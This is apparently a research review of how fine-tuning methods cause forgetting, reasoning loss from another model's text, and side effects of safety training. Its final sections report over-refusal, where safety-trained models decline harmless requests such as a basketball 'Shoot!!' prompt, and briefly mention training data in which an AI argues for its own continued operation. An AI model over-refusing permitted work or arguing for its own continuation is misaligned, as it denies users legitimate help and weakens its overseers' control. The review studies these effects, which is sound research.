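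The model first had a single peak, which started near the old abilities and had to stretch or move to reach the new task. Its overlap with the old peak fell by 0.64 under forward KL, which represents SFT, and by 0.70 under reverse KL. SFT therefore forgot slightly less, consistent with the usual account.

Chen and colleagues then gave the model a large peak near the old abilities and a small one at 0.5. Under reverse KL, the small peak moved to 3.5 and the large one barely changed. Under forward KL, every training sample came from the new task, so training moved probability from the large peak to the new task, and the large peak's overlap with the old abilities fell by 0.12. They argue that this two-peak version is more realistic because a language model already has many kinds of behaviour.

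When the small peak in the simulation started further from the new task, reverse KL began to damage the old peak as well. RL may therefore give less protection against forgetting when a task is very unlike anything the model already does.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) works out a similar case mathematically. Let the model be a mixture q = βp_o + (1 − β)p_n, where p_o is the old peak, p_n is the new one, and β is the weight on the old one. If the peaks barely overlap, SFT on new data alone has the loss

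KL(p_n ‖ q) ≈ −ln(1 − β).

With β = 0.75, the forward KL is 1.39. It reaches zero only when β is zero and the old peak has disappeared. Reverse KL is instead measured against a target αp_o + (1 − α)p_n, which includes the old behaviour, and it is smallest when β = α.

That comparison changes the target as well as the loss. Forward KL to the mixed target would also be smallest at β = α, so adding examples of old behaviour to the SFT data would protect the old peak too. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) also makes the general point that such results depend on the target distributions as well as the losses.

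A mixed target doesn't fully explain the language-model results either. In RL, the old behaviour enters the target through the penalty for moving away from the starting model. When Chen and colleagues removed that penalty, GRPO's balance between learning and forgetting stayed about the same, except for Llama models training on IFEval. The simulation also has no prompts, so old and new abilities compete directly for probability. A language model can give different answers to different prompts, which leaves the question of why training on one kind of prompt affects the others at all.

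### How well KL predicts forgetting in language models

Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across all their models, methods and tasks. A straight line therefore accounts for about 27% of the variation (R² ≈ 0.27), compared with 71% for Shenfeld and colleagues' curve in their language models.

For the two smaller models, KL divergence distinguished RL from SFT but did not reliably predict which SFT dataset would cause more forgetting. GRPO always had both the smallest KL divergence and the least forgetting. But when SFT on the model's own answers was compared with SFT on the 70B model's answers, the dataset with the larger KL divergence caused more forgetting in only two of the six cases.

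The same KL divergence can also accompany different amounts of forgetting on different tasks. Qwen 1.5B lost 14.0 points after training on its own MMLU answers, with a KL divergence of only 3.0, while Llama 1B lost nothing after learning Countdown by GRPO, with a KL divergence of 70.6. Chen and colleagues estimated each value from 100 examples, but the resulting noise is unlikely to explain a difference that large. A developer could still use KL divergence to compare runs on a single task, though a threshold from one task might be useless on another.

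*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports a more direct exception, in which an RL model retained more of its earlier ability than an SFT model despite a larger KL divergence from the starting model. The internal components responsible for the earlier task also survived better in the RL model. A model whose outputs change more can evidently keep more of the components behind its old abilities than one whose outputs change less.

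### Negative examples and skipped updates

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, proposed a different cause. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text, on seven question-answering tasks in sequence. After the final task, accuracy was on average 10.4 points below each task's best score under SFT, and 2.3 points below under GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, a harder general exam not used in training, SFT reduced the score from 47.5% to 30.6%, while GRPO raised it slightly to 48.3%.

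The size of this gap is hard to interpret because the learning rate for SFT was ten times the rate for RL. SFT also learned some tasks much better. On questions about pathology images, SFT raised the score from 21.8% to 62.2%, while GRPO raised it to 41.3%.

According to Shenfeld and colleagues, Lai's group originally credited negative examples. GRPO makes wrong answers less likely, whereas SFT only makes its targets more likely. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this idea on the chemistry task with four methods:

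| Source of correct answers | Trains on correct answers only | Also trains against wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Fixed outside data | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce, which is SFT on the current model's correct answers, preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO. SimPO, which trains on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, caused about as much forgetting as ordinary SFT. Negative examples were therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to preserve old abilities.

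Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't compare an answer with other answers to the same prompt. REINFORCE often learned less than GRPO, and learning less could itself have reduced forgetting. But with Qwen 2.5 7B on Countdown, REINFORCE gained 11.9 points and lost nothing elsewhere, while SFT on the 70B model's answers gained 10.4 points and lost 29.2 elsewhere.

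The June 2026 revision of the paper by Lai and colleagues gives a different reason, which is that GRPO skips uninformative prompts. If the model answers a prompt eight times and every answer gets the same score, each score equals the group's average and the prompt causes no update. SFT pushes the model towards the target answer even when the model already solves the problem or has no chance of solving it.

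The tests of negative examples don't rule this out, because 1–0 Reinforce also skips any prompt that the model never answers correctly. But other results suggest it isn't a complete explanation. Chen and colleagues trained models on their own answers, leaving out any prompt the model had failed in all five attempts, and the models still forgot a great deal. When Lai and colleagues removed such prompts before running GRPO, average forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. They describe their account as empirically motivated, and they did not directly measure whether updates for one task interfere with another.

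### What happens without a filter

In a simpler test, Thinking Machines had Qwen3-32B answer a broad set of chat prompts, then used SFT to train it on all of its answers, without a guide or filter. The first update should average out to zero, but the model's IFEval score still fell.

Thinking Machines' explanation starts with random variation between batches. Suppose the model gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40%. A batch of ten samples might contain eight As and two Bs, and training on it makes A too likely. The model now differs slightly from the one that wrote the data, so the remaining samples are off-policy. As training continues, the company says, errors build up as they do when a model copies an outside source.

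Random variation between batches is a plausible but incomplete explanation. A still appears about 60% of the time in the full dataset, so later batches should on average pull the model back. Random variation can keep the model moving around its starting point, but it doesn't obviously explain a steady decline. The dataset's finite size might explain more of the decline, since the model that best fits a limited set of samples isn't exactly the original.

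The learning rate also matters. According to the post, any practical rate above zero lowers the score, but the runs it shows use a rate chosen for a different experiment. A lower rate would reduce the effect of a single unrepresentative batch. Some researchers doubt that training on a model's own outputs generally damages instruction following at moderate rates. When Thinking Machines lowered the rate steadily to zero, the decline stopped, but the score didn't recover. The experiment shows that unfiltered self-training can do harm, but not how much harm a carefully tuned run would do.

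### Restoring a model after it learns new facts

The other experiment was the attempt to teach Qwen3-8B the company's internal documents. Thinking Machines measured knowledge with questions about the documents and instruction following with IFEval:

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Company knowledge | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 85% |
| Documents only | 43% | 45% |
| 70% documents, 30% chat answers from the original model | 36% | 79% |
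| The same mixture, then on-policy distillation from the original model | 41% | 83% |

Training only on documents more than doubled the knowledge score but nearly halved the instruction-following score. Mixing in the original model's chat answers prevented most of that drop, but the knowledge score was somewhat lower than with documents alone. Every mixture scored below the original 85% on instruction following, including one made up entirely of chat answers. With LoRA, the model learned less from the documents and still got worse at following instructions.

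Distillation on chat prompts then recovered most of the remaining loss. The knowledge score also rose from 36% to 41%, although this stage used no company documents. The model probably became better at answering questions with what it had already learned.

Thinking Machines suggests that instruction following was fragile because RL had trained it into only a small part of the network. Shenfeld and colleagues' results cast doubt on the evidence for this. In their experiments, RL seemed to change few weights only because the usual number format rounded tiny changes to zero. With a more precise format, the changes were no longer sparse, and performance was the same.

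The distillation result is useful to developers because they can add knowledge with SFT and repair the side effects afterwards. But distillation differs from SFT on the original model's answers in that the samples are fresh and the teacher scores each token. The table can't show how much each difference contributed.

### Whose answers, how fresh, and which loss

The strongest evidence is for using fresh samples to reduce forgetting, as long as a filter or reward selects good answers. With the same SFT loss, training a model on its own correct answers caused heavy forgetting when the answers were sampled once and little when they were sampled repeatedly. That result comes from small models on a few tasks, but the chemistry experiment with 1–0 Reinforce is consistent with it.

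Training a model on its own fresh samples doesn't always prevent forgetting. *Denser neq Better* found that SDPO, a form of on-policy self-distillation, caused much more forgetting than GRPO. ReMax, another RL algorithm that Lai and colleagues tested, reduced the MMLU-Pro score from 47.5% to 35.4% when the model reasoned before answering, although the score rose by a point when it answered directly. The training signal applied to the samples clearly matters too, even if neither negative examples nor a group average is essential.

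Which model wrote the answers probably matters most when the dataset is fixed. For example, training Qwen3-8B on its own chat answers preserved its instruction following better than training it on Qwen3-32B's. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), SFT on answers from Qwen3-32B made Gemma-3-12B-IT forget across a much broader range of tests than it did Qwen3-14B-Base. The paper attributes this to the closer match between the two Qwen models. However, the Gemma model had already been post-trained and Qwen3-14B-Base had not, so Gemma may have had more abilities to lose. The Qwen model trained on these answers even beat the RL models on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions outside the training task.

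A model can also forget parts of the task it is learning, and tests on other tasks can miss this. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracked a model's performance on individual training prompts during RL. In maths, the model kept improving on some prompts while getting worse on others, and the growing declines limited the rise in its average score. The share of problems it could solve at least once in 32 attempts fell.

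## Experiments on why another model's text can damage reasoning

Training a model on another model's ordinary chat replies can make it much worse at mathematics, even when the other model is better at it. The most likely reason is that the trained model picks up a way of working through problems that it can't use well. A little training on its own earlier replies often restores most of the lost accuracy, so a low score after training doesn't always mean the ability is gone.

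### Chat replies that lowered maths scores

The main evidence is the LessWrong study of off-model SFT, posted in May 2026. The researchers had one model answer the prompts in the Alpaca chat dataset, then used LoRA to train another model, the student, on the replies. The students included Qwen3 models of several sizes, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.1. The researchers then tested each student on 200 problems each from IFEval, MMLU, MATH-500 (competition problems) and a set of olympiad problems.

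Most students kept roughly their original scores on IFEval and MMLU. Some did much worse on MATH-500 and the olympiad problems, and the size of the drop depended on the pair of models. An MMLU answer is a single letter, while a maths problem usually needs a long chain of working. Within MATH-500, scores fell more on the harder problems. Alpaca contains a few simple maths problems, but removing them made no difference.

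With 200 problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The large drops are real, but small differences between pairs could be due to chance.

### Weak teachers, surprising text and noisy weights

Imitating a teacher that is worse at maths probably explains some of the damage, since the Llama models are poor at maths and their replies tended to harm other students. But Qwen students also lost accuracy when they learned from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both stronger models. A line fitted to all the teacher-student pairs predicted no damage only where the teacher scored about 13 points above the student. Without the Llama models, the correlation between damage and the gap in ability was 0.39.

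Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, also found that a teacher's ability is a poor guide to how well its students do. They trained five pretrained models on maths solutions from 11 teachers. The teacher's own score had an average rank correlation of only 0.23 with the student's score after training. Qwen2.5-7B scored 52.0 when trained on solutions from Qwen3-8B and 40.7 when trained on solutions from GPT-OSS-120B, although GPT-OSS-120B is better at maths than Qwen3-8B.

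Text that is very improbable under the student model may also cause erratic changes to its parameters. In the LessWrong study, the improbability of the teacher's replies correlated only weakly with the damage. The researchers also trained students on lists of three-digit numbers written by the teacher, a task borrowed from research on hidden traits passed between models. The lists were more improbable under the student model than the chat replies, but training on them did much less harm.

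I would not drop surprise altogether, though, because which tokens are surprising seems to matter.

In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on answers by Claude Opus. This lowered its score on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond from about 70% to 48%. When they left the most surprising 5% of tokens out of the loss, the score was 63%.

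Yang and colleagues found that average surprise had a correlation of 0.49 with the student's results, ignoring the sign. A measure that also uses each token's rank in the student's list of likely next tokens reached 0.86:

ratio = Σ min(rank, 100) / Σ surprisal,

where surprisal is −ln of the token's probability and lower ratios are better. A token with a probability of 5% that ranks third has a ratio of 3/3.0, or 1.0. One with a probability of 0.1% that ranks fortieth has a ratio of 40/6.9, or 5.8. A token the student already gives a probability of 90% scores 1/0.105, or 9.5, because it has almost nothing to teach. The best text is therefore unlike what the student would usually write but still among the things it might have written.

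The LessWrong researchers also tested whether SFT on outside text just adds noise to the weights. They trained a student on an equal mix of its own replies, with a "mode A" tag in the system prompt, and the teacher's replies, with a "mode B" tag. General noise would have hurt the student's maths under both tags, but at test time it did worse only under the mode B tag.

With full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, the results were the same for two Qwen students, but Llama 3.3 70B got worse in both modes. The researchers suggest that it had trouble distinguishing its own replies from those of its teacher, Llama 3.1 8B, though they don't know why this would matter only in full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning may also have damaged that model more broadly.

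### An unfamiliar way of reasoning

The researchers favor the explanation that the student adopts a reasoning style it is bad at using. They use "style" to mean a model's habits of phrasing, ordering steps, breaking up problems and checking work. Qwen models, for example, format their working with headings and mathematical notation, but stop after training on Llama 3.1 8B's replies. Earlier RL had rewarded the Qwen models for solving problems in their own style, not Llama's.

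Several results fit this account. A damaged Qwen model quickly recovered accuracy when its answer began with the opening of an answer from the original Qwen. The same openings helped Llama models much less, which suggests that the recovery didn't come only from openings giving away part of the solution. The lists of numbers also fit, since they contain no reasoning to imitate.

Training did less damage to two Qwen3 models that can switch explicit reasoning on and off when the researchers trained them with reasoning off and tested them with it on. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen3-14B on chemistry questions. Ordinary fine-tuning suppressed the model's reasoning traces, but leaving the reasoning tokens out of the loss preserved them and still improved its performance on chemistry.

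The researchers also put ten of Llama's replies in the prompt during training and removed them for testing, so that the prompt would account for the style and training would be less likely to make it permanent in the student. This reduced the damage for Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 but helped Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-4B less. Using a Qwen model's replies instead never helped.

None of these tests separates a change in wording from a change in how much of its reasoning the student model writes out. "Style" covers both, so an explanation based on style is easier to confirm than a narrower one would be.

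### Pirates and worked solutions

The pirate data described earlier tested whether unfamiliar text is harmful in itself. Students trained on their own replies in a pirate voice lost little or no accuracy, except on IFEval, which directly penalises some features of pirate talk. Off-policy data is therefore not always harmful, and a conspicuous change of voice can leave reasoning intact.

But training a model on its own text can still seriously damage its reasoning. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 800 of its own correct maths answers. The model wrote the answers without help in one version and with a full solution in its prompt in the other.

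| Training answers | Average length | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 54.8% | 92.2% |
| Own, without help | about 12,000 tokens | 51.0% | 90.9% |
| Own, solution in view | about 2,000 tokens | 20.2% | 65.5% |

Because the model could see the solution, it did not need to explore or doubt itself. In a related set of problems, words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" fell from about 183 per answer to nine. Training then taught the model to write just as confidently without the solution. Unlike a pirate voice, which changes how the reasoning sounds, the solution changed what the model had to work out. Kim and colleagues' result agrees with the style explanation, and it shows that training a model on text it wrote itself is not enough to prevent the damage.

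### The same content in different words

De la Fuente and Conmy tested the effect of authorship more directly by keeping the content of the answers roughly fixed. GPT-4.1 wrote advice that gave weight to animal welfare, and then either GPT-4.1 or the student, Qwen3.5-4B, rewrote it. They did the same with answers in which an AI system argues for its own continued operation. Students trained on their own rewrites scored 67% to 69% on GPQA-Diamond, while those trained on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 scored 57% to 60%. The student model scored 73% to 74% before this training.

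Rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger relative of the student, did no more harm than the student's own. Texts did more damage the less probable they were under the student model, which is consistent with both the surprise explanation and the style explanation. The student's rewrites did less damage than GPT-4.1's, but they also taught the intended attitudes less strongly.

These results don't fully match the LessWrong study. In the animal-welfare experiment, the source of the rewrites made no clear difference on MMLU, as expected, but it also made no clear difference on 400 MATH problems. The student lost some accuracy on the MATH problems with every version.

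Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, let student and teacher write each solution together. The student, Qwen3-8B, begins with a phrase such as "Okay, let's see", and GPT-OSS-120B supplies the next step of the solution. Small classifiers cut each passage off where it turns from connecting talk to problem-solving or back, and the other model takes over. The student writes the final answer. Training on 80,000 programming solutions gave these scores:

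| Who wrote the training solutions | LiveCodeBench-Pro | OJBench |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.4 | 18.8 |
| Teacher | 22.1 | 8.7 |
| Student, with the teacher choosing the best of five | 26.1 | 18.3 |
| Student, with the teacher's answer in view | 19.3 | 14.2 |
| Both, taking turns | 36.7 | 25.4 |

The teacher wrote up to 78% of the tokens in the joint solutions, so text mostly from another model can help a great deal if the student writes the connecting words. Training the student on its own best answers did little harm, but it learned almost nothing from them.

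Style may not explain the whole improvement, because the joint solutions may have been better training data. With a limit of 40,000 tokens, they scored about 11 points higher on OJBench than the teacher's solutions, partly because they finished sooner. The teacher's solutions improved the pretrained version of Qwen3-8B, which suggests that much of the harm comes from disrupting behavior already learned in post-training. *Weasel* (2026) describes the same problem in agents that operate websites and addresses it by keeping the expert's actions and having the student write its own reasoning for them.

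### How much of the damage is permanent

The LessWrong researchers' best evidence that the loss is shallow is that students damaged by Llama 3.1 8B's replies usually regained accuracy quickly when trained briefly on chat replies they had written themselves beforehand. Those replies were unrelated to the maths tests and too few to teach mathematics from scratch. After full fine-tuning, the Qwen students recovered completely, but Llama 3.3 70B did not.

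Other repairs worked less well. Allowing up to 64 attempts at each olympiad problem narrowed the gap between a damaged Qwen model and the original but did not close it, and RL on olympiad problems helped only some students.

De la Fuente and Conmy found that the repair also worked with a strong teacher. They trained Qwen3-32B on about 10,000 answers by Claude Opus mixed with about 3,000 of Qwen's own replies to generic prompts, and it scored 69% on GPQA-Diamond, close to its original 70%. In a single run that instead used Claude Sonnet's replies to the same generic prompts, the score was 39%, and the model gave a readable final answer to only about half of the questions. Much of the apparent loss of ability was a failure to finish, though damaged models were also less accurate on the questions they did finish.

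Timing mattered too. Adding the student's own replies only after the Opus training restored the score, but it also removed most of the behaviour the Opus answers had taught. The Opus training had made only a shallow change, so later training could easily undo both the damage and the behaviour the developer wanted.

Neither the size of a student's shift nor the drop in its score shows how much ability its weights have lost. A student that talks like a pirate has moved far from its starting point by the KL measures used in research on forgetting, but it is hardly worse at maths. A less conspicuous change in how a student sets out its working can lower its maths score far more, and most of that drop may disappear after a little more training.

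The training settings also affect the size of the drop. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* reports that a smaller learning rate can greatly reduce the loss of general capabilities, with similar gains on the target task. The LessWrong study is a forum post that relied mainly on LoRA, and its repair experiments all used one weak teacher. Its explanation of the cause is tentative, but the later experiments make the basic effect hard to dismiss.

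### Small students and much stronger reasoners

A student can also fail to benefit from good reasoning because it is too small to use it. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, called this the "learnability gap". They trained models on solutions to 7,500 maths problems, either long ones with much reflection or short ones, and averaged the results over five tests:

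| Student | Long solutions | Short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 |

The size of the teacher mattered less. Only the three smallest students, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, did better with solutions from a 3B teacher than from a 72B one. The 3B teacher was the same model as the 3B Qwen student, which scored about the same after training on its own solutions (39.4) as on the larger model's (39.7). Training on a mixture of one long solution to every four short ones raised that student's score to 45.9. These comparisons show which data worked better, but they don't show whether either kind did damage.

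In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) found that training on 8,000 long solutions by DeepSeek-R1 lowered accuracy. Gemma 3 1B kept only about a quarter of its original accuracy, and Qwen2.5-14B fell from 50% to 45%. With more of these solutions, the 14B model improved, reaching 66% after 32,000, but Qwen2.5-0.5B was still below its starting point after 220,000. Outside text can evidently teach a new way of reasoning if the model is large enough and trains on enough of it.

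Luo and colleagues attribute the damage to the length of the answers. After training on 8,000 examples, the share of Qwen answers containing reflection rose from under 5% to about 75%, and the answers became much longer. If each step has a 1% chance of an error that the model never corrects, a 20-step answer is correct 82% of the time and a 120-step answer only 30%. These accumulated errors could explain the losses in small models, but not Kim and colleagues' result, where shorter answers caused the damage.

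Sampling from the student doesn't remove the problem of mismatched styles. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared two 4B teachers with broadly similar scores. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned more from the teacher whose likely next tokens overlapped more with its own. With the less compatible teacher, on-policy distillation worked better after SFT on 200,000 of that teacher's answers. The student was a pretrained model, with less of a reasoning style to lose by copying another model.

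## Experiments in safety training

Reasoning models usually keep more of their other abilities when trained on safety data they generated themselves than on data from another model. Training on their own data doesn't prevent over-refusal, where a model declines harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Over-refusal can depend more on the mix of harmful and harmless examples than on the source of the answers.

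### ThinkSafe and two teacher-written datasets

Training a reasoning model to refuse harmful requests can make it worse at maths and science, which researchers call the "safety tax". Lee and colleagues designed ThinkSafe to avoid this by having the model write its own answers, with an instruction to refuse added before harmful prompts. A classifier called Llama-Guard-3 removes unsafe answers, and the model then trains on the rest without the instruction.

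ThinkSafe compares its method with two datasets written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. SafeChain has 40,000 examples and uses the same prompts as ThinkSafe. STAR-1 has only 1,000 examples, which a language model picked as the best of a larger set, and its reasoning refers to written safety policies.

In the table, the first number in each pair is the average of four failure rates: harmful answers on three sets of harmful prompts, and refusals of harmless prompts in a test called XSTest. Lower is better. The second number is average accuracy on four maths and science tests.

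| Model | Before training | ThinkSafe | SafeChain | STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.2 / 45.0 | 29.7 / 44.0 | 45.3 / 39.9 | 41.9 / 41.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.3 / 64.9 | 17.4 / 64.4 | 37.6 / 60.9 | 25.6 / 65.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6 / 74.5 | 5.1 / 77.2 | 31.6 / 73.9 | 20.4 / 74.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.6 / 76.1 | 4.5 / 78.4 | 29.4 / 78.7 | 15.4 / 78.6 |

ThinkSafe made every model much safer and lowered reasoning scores by at most one point. It also worked on Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, where reasoning scores changed by at most half a point.

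SafeChain is a poor representative of teacher-written data, because it made the three larger models less safe. After training on SafeChain, the 8B model gave harmful answers to 39% of the prompts in StrongREJECT, one of the three sets of harmful prompts, up from 4% before training.

STAR-1 is the stronger competitor, and its results suggest that outside data does not always damage reasoning. It made all four models safer, though less so than ThinkSafe, and preserved reasoning in the 1.7B and 4B models. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, however, it beat ThinkSafe on safety (13.6 against 19.1, where lower is safer) but reduced the reasoning score by about three points.

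STAR-1's answers were also far more surprising to the model. Their perplexity (the exponential of the average surprisal per token) under Qwen3-1.7B was 7.35, compared with 1.55 for ThinkSafe's. A small amount of surprising text evidently doesn't have to do much harm. Five passes through STAR-1 amount to 5,000 training examples, while three passes through SafeChain amount to 120,000.

### What the guide and the reasoning contribute

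Self-written data did not improve safety without the refusal instruction. Lee and colleagues had the models answer the same prompts without that instruction and, as in the SafeChain procedure, kept a prompt only if all five sampled answers were safe. Qwen3-8B's failure average rose slightly, from 19.6 to 21.3. This filter mostly keeps prompts that the model already handles well, since a prompt it answers safely half the time has only a 3% chance of getting five safe answers.

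Self-written data can also damage reasoning if it has the wrong format. When the researchers deleted the reasoning from the refusals but left it in the harmless answers, Qwen3-4B's reasoning average was 57.8 instead of 77.2, a bigger loss than either teacher-written dataset in the table caused. The researchers suspect that switching between thinking and not thinking destabilised the model's reasoning, but didn't test this.

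ThinkSafe used Llama-Guard-3 both to filter the training answers and to grade the models' answers to harmful test prompts, so the models might have just learned to satisfy that classifier. This is probably not what happened, because filtering with a different classifier, WildGuard, gave almost the same scores.

The best evidence on the effect of authorship comes from an experiment in which Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B each wrote safety data with the same prompts and refusal instruction, then trained on the other's data. Qwen's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points, compared with half a point after training on its own data. It ended at about 42, well below the DeepSeek model's own 53.8, so imitating a weaker model can't account for the whole drop. An unfamiliar reasoning style would explain it better.

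The DeepSeek model also lost some reasoning ability, but training on Qwen's answers made it safer than training on its own. Its average failure rate fell by 14.3 points with Qwen's answers, compared with 8.0 with its own. Swapping answers between a 7B and an 8B model had a similar outcome. A developer who cares only about refusals may therefore do better with another model's answers.

In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six models on safety reasoning from seven teacher models that had the relevant policies in their prompts. Larger teachers wrote safer answers, but the models trained on their reasoning weren't consistently safer. Training on small teachers' reasoning did the most damage to other abilities. Qwen2.5-14B lost about half of its score on general tests after training on reasoning from a 1.5B model.

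They also found that a student's unsafe answers tended to be the ones most like the original model's. When they sampled eight answers and chose the one whose internal representation differed most from the original model's, successful attacks fell by 28% to 35% on average. Staying close to the original model preserves the student's reasoning but can also preserve unsafe behavior. Their experiments did not include self-written data for comparison.

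### Answers sampled once or throughout training

ThinkSafe samples all its answers before training. This approach caused heavy forgetting in some of the experiments described earlier but little here, perhaps because the training set includes many ordinary answers to harmless prompts and because LoRA limits how far the weights can move.

Fresh samples still gave slightly better reasoning. On Qwen3-0.6B, Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe with GRPO and with on-policy self-distillation, in which only the teacher received the refusal instruction. They also tested ThinkSafe with a KL penalty that keeps the model's answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's.

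| Method | Failure average | Reasoning | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkSafe | 29.7 | 44.0 | 3.1 |
| ThinkSafe with KL penalty | 26.4 | 45.5 | 3.5 |
| GRPO | 37.0 | 45.7 | 21.3 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9 | 45.7 | 37.2 |

The penalty recovered nearly all of the missing reasoning with a small fraction of the compute needed for fresh sampling. However, this result comes from only one very small model. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) argues that a model doesn't fully learn the teacher's corrections through SFT on self-written safety data, citing the large KL divergence from the guided model that remains after training.

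An outside teacher can also score a student's samples instead of writing answers for it. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) tested both methods with a teacher, SafeLM-1.7B, whose pretraining had included safety data. Scoring the student's samples transferred more of the teacher's safety and largely preserved the student's general knowledge. Copying the teacher's answers could leave the student less robust than ordinary safety training did.

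### Over-refusal as a cost of imitation

The clearest case of over-refusal after imitation comes from models that reason about images and text. In *Safe in Its Own Words*, Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) started from Think-in-Safety, a dataset with reasoning written by a stronger outside model. Their method, Self-Guided Safety Alignment, kept the dataset's 4,055 inputs but had the model being trained write new answers under guidance. They used the same training settings for both versions of the dataset.

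| Model and training answers | Attacks that succeeded | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CoT, no safety training | 58.1% | 30.7% |
| LLaVA-CoT, teacher's answers | 2.8% | 71.7% |
| LLaVA-CoT, own answers | 1.7% | 55.9% |
| R1-OneVision, no safety training | 60.3% | 33.4% |
| R1-OneVision, teacher's answers | 1.3% | 69.5% |
| R1-OneVision, own answers | 2.6% | 58.7% |

In one example, the image shows a basketball game and the question is whether the sentence "Shoot!!" is safe. The model trained on the teacher's answers identifies the basketball meaning in its reasoning, but also raises the other meaning as a concern and refuses. The model trained on its own answers classifies the sentence as safe.

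Yousaf and colleagues suggest that a student inherits its teacher's refusal threshold. That may be part of the explanation, but self-written data still raised over-refusal by about 25 points in both models.

The size of the improvement also depends on the test. The over-refusal figure averages two benchmarks. In one of them, MMSafetyAware, the model judges whether a sentence is safe, and a wrong judgement isn't quite the same as refusing to help. LLaVA-CoT got 45% of these judgements wrong before any safety training. The other, MOSSBench, uses harmless queries that look risky. There, the model's over-refusal rose sharply with both kinds of training data, from 16.3% to 61.3% with the teacher's answers and to 54.3% with its own.

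Self-written data even did worse than the teacher's answers on one group of MOSSBench images, which show something dangerous along with a sign forbidding it. The model refused 71.8% of requests with these images after training on self-written data, compared with 62.0% after training on the teacher's answers.

Training a text-only model only on refusals it wrote itself can cause severe over-refusal. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026) adapted the ThinkSafe recipe to make Qwen3-8B refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. After training only on refusals, the model refused 85% of the targeted requests, up from 9%, but also 74% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, up from 2%.

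In separate runs that included harmless prompts, over-refusal seemed to depend on who wrote the answers to those prompts. Over-refusal on XSTest was 15.2% (38 prompts) with SafeChain's answers and 5.2% (13 prompts) with the model's own. The two training sets weren't perfectly matched, so authorship may not explain the whole difference.

Choosing better harmless prompts helped at least as much. López-Ávila and colleagues added pairs of requests on the same topic, one manipulative and one legitimate. On new pairs, the model's refusal rate fell from 33% to 4% for legitimate requests, but only from 92% to 88% for manipulative ones.

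Their project also shows that a model can fail to write the training data it needs. Even with the refusal instruction, the first attempt produced no acceptable refusal for a fifth of the harmful prompts. In ThinkSafe, by contrast, the filter rejected only 0.16% of Qwen3-8B's answers to harmful prompts. One likely reason for the difference is that the model in their project didn't already treat most of the political requests as harmful. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced the share of prompts without an acceptable refusal to 0.2%. Dropping the failed prompts instead would have removed the cases the model most needed to learn.

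### Why reasoning and answers needed separate guides

ThinkSafe's short instruction worked poorly when the harmful request was in a picture. In a test on LLaVA-CoT without any training, it reduced the attack success rate from 70.1% to 51.5%. For the same kind of request in text, the rate fell from 55.6% to zero, although LLaVA-CoT skips its usual reasoning mode when there is no image.

Yousaf and colleagues found that safe reasoning didn't reliably lead to a safe answer. A model could identify the danger and then carry out the request anyway. Guiding only the answer can produce a refusal that follows reasoning in which the model plans to help, and SFT then trains the model on that reasoning too.

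Their method therefore calls the model three times for each harmful input:

1. The model reasons about the request with a general safety instruction in its prompt.
2. It rewrites that reasoning to explain why the request is harmful and why it should decline.
3. It writes a final answer based on the new reasoning, following separate instructions for a specific refusal and a safe alternative.

For harmless inputs, the model answers once without a guide. The researchers added the stages one at a time and trained LLaVA-CoT on the resulting data. The attack success rate fell to 40.5% with the general instruction, 29.9% after adding guided reasoning and 1.7% after adding the guided answer. That last stage raised over-refusal on MMSafetyAware only slightly, from 53.6% to 57.5%.

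The order of the calls matters as well as their content. When the researchers put both guides into one prompt, 61.5% of attacks that put harmful text in images succeeded after training, compared with 2.0% when they used three calls.

Each refusal begins with one of ten openings that the researchers wrote, such as "I have to decline this request, as", and the model writes the rest. The comparison with Think-in-Safety doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the refusals, because their form and the instructions also differ.

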